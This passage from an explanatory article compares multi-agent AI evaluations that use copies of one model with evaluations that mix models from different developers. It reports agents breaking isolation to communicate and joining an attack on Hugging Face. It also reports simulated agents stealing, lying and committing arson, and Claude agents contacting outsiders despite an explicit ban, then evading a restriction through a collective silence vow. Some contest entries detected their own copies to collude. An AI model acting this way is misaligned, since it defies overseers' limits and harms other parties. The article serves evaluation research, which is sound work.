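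Since the names were hidden, the voters probably responded to something in how the finalists argued or played, such as a familiar style of reasoning, but the study doesn't identify what it was. It also doesn't show what would happen with more at stake, because the models received no reward for winning.

A test with copies can't detect this kind of favouritism, because every player is equally related to every other. In a mixed population, the favouritism could lead one developer's agents to vote as a bloc without any agreement between them. It also makes an agent's chance of winning depend on who else is in the game. Murphy notes that this conflicts with the benchmark's ranking method, which gives each model one fixed level of skill.

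### Models from different developers are alike too

If rival models behaved almost identically, copies of one model would be a good substitute for a mixed group. There is some evidence that rival models behave similarly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 71 on another. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

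On the smaller leaderboard, Stanford's Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, run by Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

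Sharing a developer increased agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, agreement also rose by more than 5 points when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation. The strongest models, which companies are most likely to deploy, thus tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different developers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that the number of providers in a mixed system may overstate its diversity.

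Different models still agree with each other much less than copies do. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer uses the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would get none (0.75²⁰). With 20 employers using different language models, the figure was around 20%. A test with copies would therefore greatly overestimate how many applicants get no interview, and a calculation that treated the models as independent would greatly underestimate it.

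Different models may also share the rules that made copies act together in the participation task. Ezaki and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini Flash models made the same choice for 91% to 95% of the identifiers when the target was between a fifth and a third, compared with the 53% expected if they chose independently. They used a small set of specially designed identifiers for this comparison and did not run groups that mixed the models.

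Models differ much more in how they treat a partner. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models from seven developers. The models scored almost alike on coordination, but in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. Copies may therefore be a tolerable substitute for rival models in tests of whether agents make the same factual mistake, but they are a poor one in tests of cooperation, because the result depends heavily on which model the tester copied.

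### When the real group consists of copies

A copy test measures the right population when one organisation runs many instances of one model for its own work. Anthropic does this when it sends separate Claude agents to search different parts of open-source software for security flaws. It also gave 45 agents a shared forum, identical instructions and the same 15 projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, so copies that can communicate and build up different histories don't always duplicate each other's work.

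With Claude Mythos Preview, the group of 45 agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the areas the separate agents had to search. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, and only 12 flaws were found by both. A company that plans to run such a group learns more by testing it directly than by adding other developers' models that it will never use.

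The test still has to reproduce how the agents will run, including any way they might communicate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a security evaluation in July 2026. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation ran several OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one, so the agents came from one developer but were not all copies of one model.

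## How a model's conduct changes among other developers' models

An agent that works among other developers' agents is harder to test than one that works only with copies of itself, because its conduct may depend on how the others behave. A model that never steals among copies of itself might steal after others steal from it, and one that fights constantly among copies might stop when nobody fights back. Emergence AI, a New York startup that develops AI agents, calls such changes in a model's rule-keeping "normative drift". In 2026, the company ran two large simulations that compare same-model groups with a mixed one.

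### Five versions of one town

In *Emergence World*, from May 2026, ten agents inhabit a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them.

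Agents use more than 120 software tools to do things like move around, send messages and propose laws. Three tools let them punch another agent, steal up to ten credits, or set fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. The instructions and tool descriptions label these acts as crimes. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it, and the agents can vote to remove an agent permanently.

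The setup encourages some conflict. Agents need to maintain their "influence", and the instructions list punching as one way to do so, although they add that physical violence is criminal. One agent, Anchor, is a "conflict mediator" instructed to provoke disagreement, including through physical confrontation. The violation counts therefore don't show how often these models would break rules in ordinary work, but they can still be compared across the five worlds because all five had the same roles, rules and tools.

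Four worlds each ran on a single model. In the fifth, three agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5 mini.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Ten Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| Ten Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| Ten GPT-5 mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 |

The GPT-5 mini agents broke few rules but failed to do what they needed to survive. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, while the company's announcement of *Emergence World* gives a total of 352. Neither explains the difference. The paper is also inconsistent about an agent called Flora, attributing 28 arsons to it in one table and 56 in an appendix. The calculations below use 237 because only that total comes with a breakdown by model.

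In the same-model worlds, all ten Claude agents and all ten Gemini agents survived, and every Grok and GPT-5 mini agent died. Five agents would have survived in the mixed world if each model had fared the same way there, but only three did. At least two Claude or Gemini agents therefore died. One was probably Mira, a Gemini agent that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

On several other measures, the mixed world fell outside the range of the same-model worlds, so no average of their results could have matched it. Its agents published 360 posts, while the most in any other world was 281. They gave each other 4.44 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.40 in the Gemini world and 0.81 in the Claude world.

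### Three violations in 8,168 actions

Press coverage drew attention to the Claude agents. Donmez (2026) reported that they were peaceful among themselves but turned to theft, coercion and other misconduct in the mixed world. Tech Monitor also described agents that followed the rules among copies of themselves but began breaking them among other models. The company's announcement encouraged this reading by suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

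The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, or about one in 2,700. Kade committed all three in a single episode on the tenth day, when it threatened Flora, a Gemini agent, once and stole from it twice. Flora had already burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade's other 4,119 actions broke no rules, and neither did any by Lovely, the other Claude agent. The threat is not on the paper's list of acts that count as violations, so a strict count would be two.

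Nobody burned down homes in the Claude world, so its agents had no arson to retaliate against. Their zero rate shows how Claude agents behave when nobody attacks them. Copies of a peaceful model don't create the situations that would test its restraint. The Overcooked agents had a similar problem, failing when a person put plates in unexpected places.

The difference between Kade's records in the two worlds could also be due to chance. Kade made 1,826 actions in the Claude world without a violation. At its mixed-world rate, it would have committed 1.3 violations there on average, and the probability of committing none would be about 26% if violations occurred independently. The clean record of all ten Claude agents is stronger evidence that the surroundings mattered, but the evidence from the mixed world is still one episode.

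Deception changed in the opposite direction. Agents can break the rules by lying, without using a criminal tool, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag possible lies and then checked them against the simulation's records. In the Claude world, which had no violent crime, they confirmed 18 cases in which agents claimed to have no credits, usually while asking others for help, when they still held some. At the same rate per agent, the two Claude agents in the mixed world would have produced three or four cases, but the researchers confirmed none. This difference could easily be chance too, because a lie sent to five agents counts as five cases, and all the flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

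### What the same-model worlds would have predicted

Grok's conduct changed the most. Its agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions among copies of themselves and 0.4% in the mixed world. The table multiplies each model's rate among copies by the number of actions it took in the mixed world. This comparison isn't in the paper, and it is approximate because the action counts for Gemini and GPT-5 mini were calculated by dividing their violations by their published rates, which are rounded.

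| Model | Rate among copies | Rate in the mixed world | Actions in the mixed world | Violations predicted | Violations observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | about 5,200 | 276 | 219 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 2,277 | 105 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | about 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 8,168 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | about 16,600 | 385 | 237 |

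If each model broke rules at the same rate regardless of which models were around it, there would have been 385 violations, about 60% more than the 237 observed. Grok committed 95 fewer violations than predicted and Gemini 57 fewer, while GPT-5 mini and Claude together committed four more.

A tester couldn't have made this prediction in advance, because the number of actions a model's agents take depends on the mix of models. Agents stop acting when they die, so a model whose agents survive takes a larger share of all actions. The two Claude agents were a fifth of the agents in the mixed world but took about half of the actions. Kade alone took more than twice as many actions there as in the Claude world.

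With only the same-model results, a tester would have to work from violations per agent. Those were 68.3 for Gemini, 18.3 for Grok, 0.2 for GPT-5 mini and none for Claude. Three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT-5 mini agents and two Claude agents would then commit

3 × 68.3 + 3 × 18.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0 ≈ 260

violations. This is close to 237, but only because the errors partly cancel. It overestimates Grok's violations by 45 and underestimates those of the other models by 22. Against the company's total of 352, it is about a quarter too low.

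The data therefore don't settle whether mixing the models made the world more or less lawful overall. heise online's *Research simulation* concluded that the mixed world combined "the worst of all worlds", while the company's announcement suggested that mixing may partly prevent runaway escalation. The drop in Grok's rate is harder to explain by differences in counting. If the 115 extra violations in the company's count were distributed among the models in the same proportions as the others, Grok's rate would rise only to about 0.7%. Nearly all of them would have to be Grok's to erase the drop.

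Gemini's fall from 5.3% to 4.2% is much weaker evidence. Two of its agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91%. The third, Anchor, committed three, although its instructions were to provoke conflict. The three agents' rates were 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so agents running the same model in the same world differed far more than the model's average changed between worlds. With this much variation, three agents are a small sample of Gemini's behavior.

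The mixed world assigned each role to one model, without the rotation that Roytburg and Ippolito used, so part of Grok's drop could come from the three roles it received. The risk researcher, Kade's role, offers a partial check, since it broke rules in 3.6% of its actions in the Grok world and in none in the Claude world. The model therefore made a large difference in that role, but this doesn't show how Grok would have behaved in its three mixed-world roles among other Groks.

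### Drift, retaliation or death

The researchers attribute Grok's improvement to the "low-violation majority" around it, but elsewhere they praise the two Claude agents for continuing their joint research despite a "high-violation majority". These descriptions of the same world conflict. Only four of the ten agents ran on models that rarely broke rules among copies of themselves, although these four took slightly more than half of the actions.

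The researchers also say that agents changed after extended interaction with other models. If the Grok agents had gradually learned their neighbours' norms, they should have started out violent and calmed down. The daily counts suggest instead that the mixed world was calmer from the start. On the first day, an automated classifier flagged five violations there, compared with 51 in the Grok world and 14 in the Gemini world. If the mixed world's three Grok and three Gemini agents had behaved as they did among copies, there would have been about 20. These counts are rough because they include failed attempts and agents' later mentions of violations, and one quiet day could be luck.

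Retaliation could explain a fast change in conduct better than learning could. In the Grok world, the agent Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor punched back within a minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole from it, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations. Since all of them ran on Grok, both the attacks and the retaliation counted towards Grok's violation rate.

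Suppose, for illustration, that a Grok agent responds to a violation with one of its own 90% of the time. Among copies of itself, one unprovoked violation would lead to an average of 0.9 more, then 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, including the first. Among agents that never retaliate, the total would be one, so Grok's violation rate would fall tenfold with no change in its norms.

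If the Grok agents answered most attacks, as this account suggests, they should have committed more than ten violations, because Flora and Mira attacked other agents throughout much of the mixed run. Perhaps Flora and Mira rarely attacked them, or the Grok agents died before the worst of the violence. The three Grok agents took 2,277 actions in total, while the Claude agents averaged more than 4,000 each, which suggests that the Grok agents had fairly short lives. The company has released its logs, so others can check who attacked whom and when.

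Kade's conduct fits retaliation better than learned crime. It stole credits from the agent that had burned its home, and there is no sign that it stole from anyone else, as an agent with a general habit of stealing presumably would have. Placing one scripted arsonist in a world of Claude agents would test this. If they responded as Kade did, the provocation would explain the response without any influence from other models' norms.

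Deaths can also make a population look better behaved. The mixed world's cumulative violations rose quickly and then flattened. The paper suggests that the behaviour may have reached its limit or that the population may have developed some restraint. The company's announcement adds that the curve flattened when seven of the ten agents died. If the worst offenders were among the dead, violations could have stopped without the survivors becoming more lawful. The rate per action avoids part of this problem, because dead agents take no actions, but it still combines periods when an agent had very different neighbours.

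### How much the first study can support

Emergence AI ran each world several times but published detailed figures for only one "representative" run of each. It reports that the broad pattern held across runs while the numbers varied. Without detailed figures for the other runs, readers can't tell whether a change from 5.3% to 4.2% is larger than the usual variation between identical worlds. The paper does not claim to rank the models or to establish what caused their behaviour.

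The simulation used cheap versions of the models because it needs so many calls, and the Grok version did no extended reasoning before acting. Stronger models might react differently to the same neighbours.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as an enterprise AI startup, and *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that it helps small businesses build applications with AI. In its announcement, the company argues that training alone cannot reliably constrain agents, and that formally verified safety systems, which use mathematical proof to rule out certain actions, must become a basic layer of autonomous AI. A company that builds agent systems may benefit if customers accept that a safe model isn't enough. The released prompts and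 logs partly offset this concern, because outsiders can use them to test the claims.

### The second round

Emergence AI published *Emergence World 2* on 15 September 2026. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that the simulation started on 29 June with eight worlds in identical states. Seven worlds each had ten agents running on one model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth used a mix of models. According to Inc. Russia, most worlds ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, so their raw totals are not directly comparable.

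The mixed world again seems to have reduced some agents' harmful acts. Inc. Russia reports that some agents committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful acts a day among copies of themselves but almost none among other models. Grok agents remained more likely than the others to commit violent or illegal acts in the mixed world. In the first study, by contrast, Gemini agents were by far the worst offenders in the mixed world, but both companies' models had changed between the studies.

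The Grok world collapsed on its fourth day, as it had in May with an older Grok model. All ten agents ran out of energy, and the simulation removed them 24 hours later. A same-model world that dies so early can't show how its model would handle anything that comes afterwards. This mattered because the researchers had planned three attacks on each world:

- From the fourth day, agents received messages that promised free credits and tried to make them run harmful code.
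- On the tenth day, a forged notice from the town hall warned that human lawmakers planned to shut down leading AI systems, including the agents' world.
- On the thirteenth day, a search tool appeared that let agents read each other's private diaries. The researchers told the agents openly that it came from a security breach.

The Grok world ended too early to face them, so only the mixed world could show how Grok agents behave under attack.

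In the seven worlds that faced the first attack, agents recognised the threat and warned others. But some kept interacting with the harmful content or saved it in their long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. An evaluation that tested only whether the model could spot a fraudulent message would have missed this behaviour.

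Mixing models did not protect the population from the forged notice. In every world, agents began acting on the claim without first checking it. If copies of a model all tend to skip the same check, adding other models should help only if at least one of them makes it, and apparently none did in time. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer.

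The worlds differed in how they recovered. Some DeepSeek agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, though the false version kept circulating. The Claude agents took two days to correct it publicly. Within 78 minutes, agents in the Gemini world had passed a law to preserve their legacy, and over the next five days they approved several more constitutional changes, one of which abolished the central bank. These figures show how quickly each group of copies corrects itself, but not whether one DeepSeek agent could persuade nine agents from other developers.

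Claude behaved worse than in the first study, which used a different Claude model. Its agents contacted people outside the simulation without being told to, and four people replied. The agents kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed off contact, the agents jointly adopted a vow of silence and sent each other about 81% fewer messages, despite instructions to keep working. All ten agents used the same model, and agents that reason alike may find it easier to keep a vow that needs everyone's support. The study can't show whether the vow would have held among agents from other developers.

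The agents also invented their own vocabulary. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports that researchers could not understand nearly 55% of messages in the Gemini world at the peak, about 50% in the GPT world and more than 40% in the Claude world. The share was about 20% for DeepSeek and usually below 5% for Qwen and Mistral. In the Claude world, "name-first" came to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it, and agents used it 1,065 times.

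Agents from different developers could also form such conventions. In the mixed world, "cold read" came to mean an independent check to settle a dispute, and agents used it 1,472 times. If both counts cover the full runs, that is about 70 uses a day, compared with about 67 for "name-first" among the Claude agents. The Hanabi agents that failed with strangers had no chance to agree on a code, whereas these agents had three weeks and a common language for explaining new terms. An agent from another developer that joined late would still encounter a vocabulary it had not helped build, and a test that starts every agent on the same day doesn't include that case.

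The researchers ran each of the eight worlds only once and warn that the results show what can happen, not how often it will.

### Evidence from outside Emergence AI

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, also runs agents built on different models in one environment for long periods. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the project grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. The agents work on goals that last one to three weeks, such as setting up merchandise stores, reducing global poverty or forecasting the effects of AI.

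The Village has no parallel group of copies of the same agent for comparison, so an agent's unusual behaviour there could come from its neighbours, its current goal, its own history or the people who write to it. Andon Labs' competing vending machines have the same limitation when each round has a different line-up of models and few repeats.

Lee's pricing markets offer a cleaner comparison, because they include same-model groups and run every line-up more than once. DeepSeek charged higher prices when competing with Gemini firms, but a drift in norms isn't needed to explain this either, since a seller that only wants profit has reason to raise its price when its rivals keep theirs high.

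## How to build and score a test with mixed partners

A test with mixed partners requires decisions that a copy test doesn't. The tester has to choose the partners, keep some of them hidden from the agent's developers, decide how many seats each model gets and who speaks first, and combine the results into a score. Each decision can change which model ranks highest.

### Choosing the partners

The partners should resemble the agents that the tested agent will meet, which are not always its competitors. A shop's sales agent mostly meets customers' assistants, so a test against other sales agents would be a poor measure of how well it does its job.

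A partner also includes the instructions, memory and tools that developers add to a model, which researchers call scaffolding. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark that ranks language models by cross-play, tests each model with and without extra scaffolding. It helped weaker models a lot and the strongest ones only a little. Grok 4 rose from fifth place to third and o4-mini from eighth to sixth, while GPT-5 stayed strong, but by a smaller margin. A test of bare models can therefore rank them differently from the products built on them.

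Testers can usually pay for access to a rival's model, but they rarely know what instructions and tools the rival's customers use. They can approximate these by giving each rival model several plausible sets of instructions and checking whether the results hold. Providers can refuse access or retire a model, but testers can keep using an open-weight model once they have downloaded it. Scripted partners, such as the programs Yadav and colleagues used, which answer every request truthfully, are cheaper and never change. They can create situations that copies never would, but they don't show how a real rival would react.

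A long list of similar partners adds little to a test. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated soccer, started with ten teams trained with different methods and kept three as fixed opponents for evaluation. The researchers chose them using Nash averaging, which gives no extra weight to near-duplicates. The three teams played differently and had no consistent order of strength.

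### Hidden partners in Melting Pot

Test partners are no longer unfamiliar if developers can practise with them. Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, prevents this by keeping the partners secret until the test. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. The second version has more than 50 games and 250 scenarios.

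The agents under test are the "focal" agents and the hidden partners are the "background" agents. A test has four steps:

1. The developer trains a population of focal agents, with unlimited access to the game but none to the background agents.
2. The organisers train the background agents separately and reward each for a particular behaviour. For a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained a specialist in each move. They watch each candidate for 10 to 30 games and reject any that doesn't behave as intended.
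3. The organisers fill some seats with focal agents and the rest with background agents. In "resident" mode the focal agents are the majority, and in "visitor" mode they are the minority.
4. The agents play without any further training, and the organisers score the focal agents.

If there are m focal agents and R₁ to R_m are their expected returns, the score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m

The background agents' returns don't count towards this score. The organisers can report them separately, to show whether the newcomers do well at the others' expense.

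*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that shows why both modes are useful. Sixteen players plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour ripens faster as it becomes more common, so everyone gains if one colour takes over. Each player earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green, and the focal agents do best by planting green too. In another, fourteen focal agents play with two background agents that plant red or green. Agents that have only played among themselves may be good at establishing a colour but bad at adopting one that others have established.

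In the 2021 experiments, some agents received the group's average reward instead of their own. In two games they did about as well in training as selfish agents, but in the hidden scenarios they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defecting strangers exploited them.

Melting Pot also includes a copy test, called "universalization" mode, in which the organisers put a copy of one trained agent in every seat to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. In a chemistry game, one group of agents did well in training and in the other scenarios but poorly in the copy test, because its members had specialised in different jobs.

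Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so the organisers usually rescale them. An agent that acts at random sets the zero, and an agent trained on the test scenario itself sets the top of the scale. Agapiou and colleagues warn that rescaling can mislead. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks. In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. Testers should therefore publish the raw scores too.

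### The Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the Melting Pot design to language-model agents. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played short games on a reality show. They wrote what they wanted to do in ordinary language, and a program called the game master, which also used a language model, decided what happened.

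During a two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the 25 teams' final agents on 14 hidden scenarios with new settings and new partners. They designed the background partners to follow familiar human patterns, such as naive generosity, stubbornness, or cooperation that depends on what others do. The contest used both resident and visitor modes. Finally, the five best entries and a baseline called the "rational agent" played one another.

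The average score on the hidden scenarios was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five entries did significantly better than the baseline. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in the development phase. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been fitted too closely to the public scenarios, a problem that hidden partners are meant to expose.

The table shows how the finalists did before and after they met each other. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

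| Entry | Hidden scenarios: rating (rank of 26) | Final cross-play: rating (rank of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| Super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| Cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |

MegaMind ranked first on the hidden scenarios but last, behind the baseline, when its partners were the other finalists. This drop is smaller than it looks. MegaMind's 24-point lead over Cgcal in the first ranking corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 53%, so the two were nearly tied. Three other ways of combining the final results put MegaMind fourth.

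The method of combining results mattered even more in the first stage. Smith and colleagues used five methods to rank the entries from the same games, and Cgcal ranked anywhere from second to thirteenth. In the final, every method they used put Cgcal first.

Every entry ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and teams submitted only the scaffolding. This kept richer teams from winning by buying a better model, but the contest therefore can't show how models from different developers interact. The results do show how much scaffolding alone can matter. By the Elo formula, the top entry on the hidden scenarios would beat the bottom one about 73% of the time.

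Two teams tried to make their agents recognise copies of themselves. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and switched strategy depending on whether it found any, while another agent used "clone detection" to encourage cooperation among identical agents. They ranked only 23rd and 20th by Elo, but recognising copies does help in a test where the tested agent fills many seats. Testers can check for this by comparing an agent's results in resident and visitor mode, since recognising copies can't help an agent when no copies are present.

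### Filling the seats

In a group test, the tester has to decide how many copies of each model to include. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) places one newcomer among five copies of another model in a collective-risk dilemma, a game in which players risk losing the money they have kept unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. The table shows the average payoff per player.

| Five residents | One newcomer | Resident model among copies only | Residents with the newcomer | Newcomer |
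|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.75 | 17.38 | 21.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.52 | 16.14 | 14.90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-235B | 20.00 | 13.96 | 14.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.79 | 13.82 | 11.80 |

When each model is grouped only with copies of itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 earns more than GPT-5.6 Luna. When the two share a group, Luna earns more than Claude, both as the newcomer and as a resident. A buyer who chose between them using only the scores from groups of copies would pick the model that earns less in a mixed group.

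In the third row, replacing one of six Gemini agents with a Qwen agent lowers the other five agents' payoff by 30%. Weighting the two copy scores by seats would predict an average of about 18.5 for the mixed group, but the actual average is about 14.0.

A tester should run at least the two extremes, with the tested model holding one seat and with it holding all but one. With two models and six seats there are only five mixed compositions, so running them all is often feasible. Running them all also shows whether the result changes gradually or jumps as the tested model gains seats.

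Each model should take each role equally often, as in Roytburg and Ippolito's rotating design. In conversations, testers should run every pair in both speaking orders, because the order made a large difference to some pairs in the maze.

### From a table of scores to a ranking

Suppose three models cooperate in pairs, and both partners receive the same score between 0 and 1. The table averages over both speaking orders.

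| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The copy test ranks A first with 0.9, B second with 0.8 and C last with 0.7. Now suppose that 20% of the agents a model meets are A, 50% are B and 30% are C. A model's expected score is its score with each partner multiplied by that partner's share of its encounters:

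- A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.56
- B: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.69
- C: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.68

A falls from first to last because it works badly with its partners in four out of five encounters. B and C score almost the same.

An average can hide a serious failure with one partner, so the tester should also report each model's worst result. A and B both score 0.4 when paired with each other, while C never scores below 0.6. A company that can't choose its partners and wants to avoid serious failures might prefer C, even though C has the lowest copy score and comes second on average.

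The ranking also depends on the shares:

| Shares of A, B and C | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | B, C, A |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 | C, B, A |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.64 | A, C, B |

Moving a tenth of the encounters from B to A puts C first. In the first table, B scores 0.1 more than C when paired with B, 0.2 less when paired with A, and the same when paired with C. B therefore beats C overall only if B's share of encounters is more than twice A's. If B and C have equal shares, A comes first when its share exceeds 40%.

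A model can thus look best simply because it is common. Between A and B, the best choice is whichever one nearly everyone else uses.

The shares should reflect how often agents meet each model, which can differ from market shares. If the models in this example never met their own copies, A's expected score in the first population would be 0.48, B's 0.58 and C's 0.67, which would put C clearly first. Agents may also choose whom to deal with. In a simulated social network, Roytburg and Ippolito measure how much more often one model's agents comment on another's posts than they would if agents mixed at random.

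### Why the population decides the ranking

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues were apparently the first to treat this problem formally for AI agents, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They point out that a developer can inflate an agent's Elo rating by adding many copies of an opponent the agent beats.

In an example like rock-paper-scissors, agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. Each agent also scores 50% against its own copy, so all three average 50%. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's average to about 38% and raises B's to about 62%, so B now looks like the best agent even though none of the agents has changed.

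Their solution, Nash averaging, uses the match results to set the weights. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents to send into a match. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mixture, and each agent's share of the equilibrium mixture becomes its weight in the average. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. In the example, the original three agents each get a weight of one third. When a second C is added, the two Cs split C's third, and all four agents still tie.

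For cooperative tests, one can treat each partner as a task and imagine an adversary who picks the hardest mixture of partners. For the three models above, the adversary would choose A half the time, B half the time, and never C. A and C would then each score 0.65, and B would score 0.60. B ranks first in the first population but last here because the adversary's mixture contains far more of A than that population does.

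Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control of the weights away from the user, who may have good reasons to prefer different ones. The weights can also jump after a small change in the results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks and has no way to give important tasks more weight. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) extends the idea by letting the equilibrium, and so the ranking, vary with the situation.

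Nash averaging is useful for finding a small set of demanding partners and ignoring duplicates. But a developer who knows roughly which agents its product will meet should weight partners by how often the product is likely to meet them.

### How many runs each pairing needs

If each run simply succeeds or fails, and a pair succeeds with probability p, the 95% margin of error after n runs is about

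1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5, the margin of error is 0.14 with 50 runs, 0.10 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. Sun and colleagues used 50 runs for each combination of task and pair, which is enough to detect large gaps but not small ones.

In the example with three models, 100 runs of each pairing would give a margin of error of about 0.07 on the 0.12 gap between C and A, so the tester could be fairly confident that A is worse. The gap between B and C is only 0.01, and shrinking the margin to that size would take roughly 3,300 runs of each pairing, so a tie is the accurate result to report. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) also finds that close ranks on public leaderboards often don't show that one system is better than the other.

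Testers can compare pairings more precisely with the same number of runs by giving every pairing the same mazes or starting positions, so that no pairing gets an easier set. They can also give more runs to the pairings that carry the most weight in the final score. When B makes up half of all encounters, an error in B's score with its copy matters more than an error in its score with A.

Agents' results in the same game are not independent, since one player's win is another's loss. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which tests language models on strategy board games, therefore estimates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole matches at random from the results and recalculating the ranking each time.

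### When the full matrix costs too much

A developer who wants to evaluate one model only needs to pair it with each of the others. With the 32 models in the maze study, that means testing it with 31 partners in both speaking orders, which is 62 ordered pairings instead of the 992 needed to rank all the models.

A tester who leaves out rare partners can calculate how much they could change the result. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the untested partners make up a share s of encounters, those encounters can add between 0 and s to the expected score. Suppose B's developer has no access to model A, which makes up 20% of encounters. If the results with B and C contribute 0.61, B's expected score is between 0.61 and 0.81.

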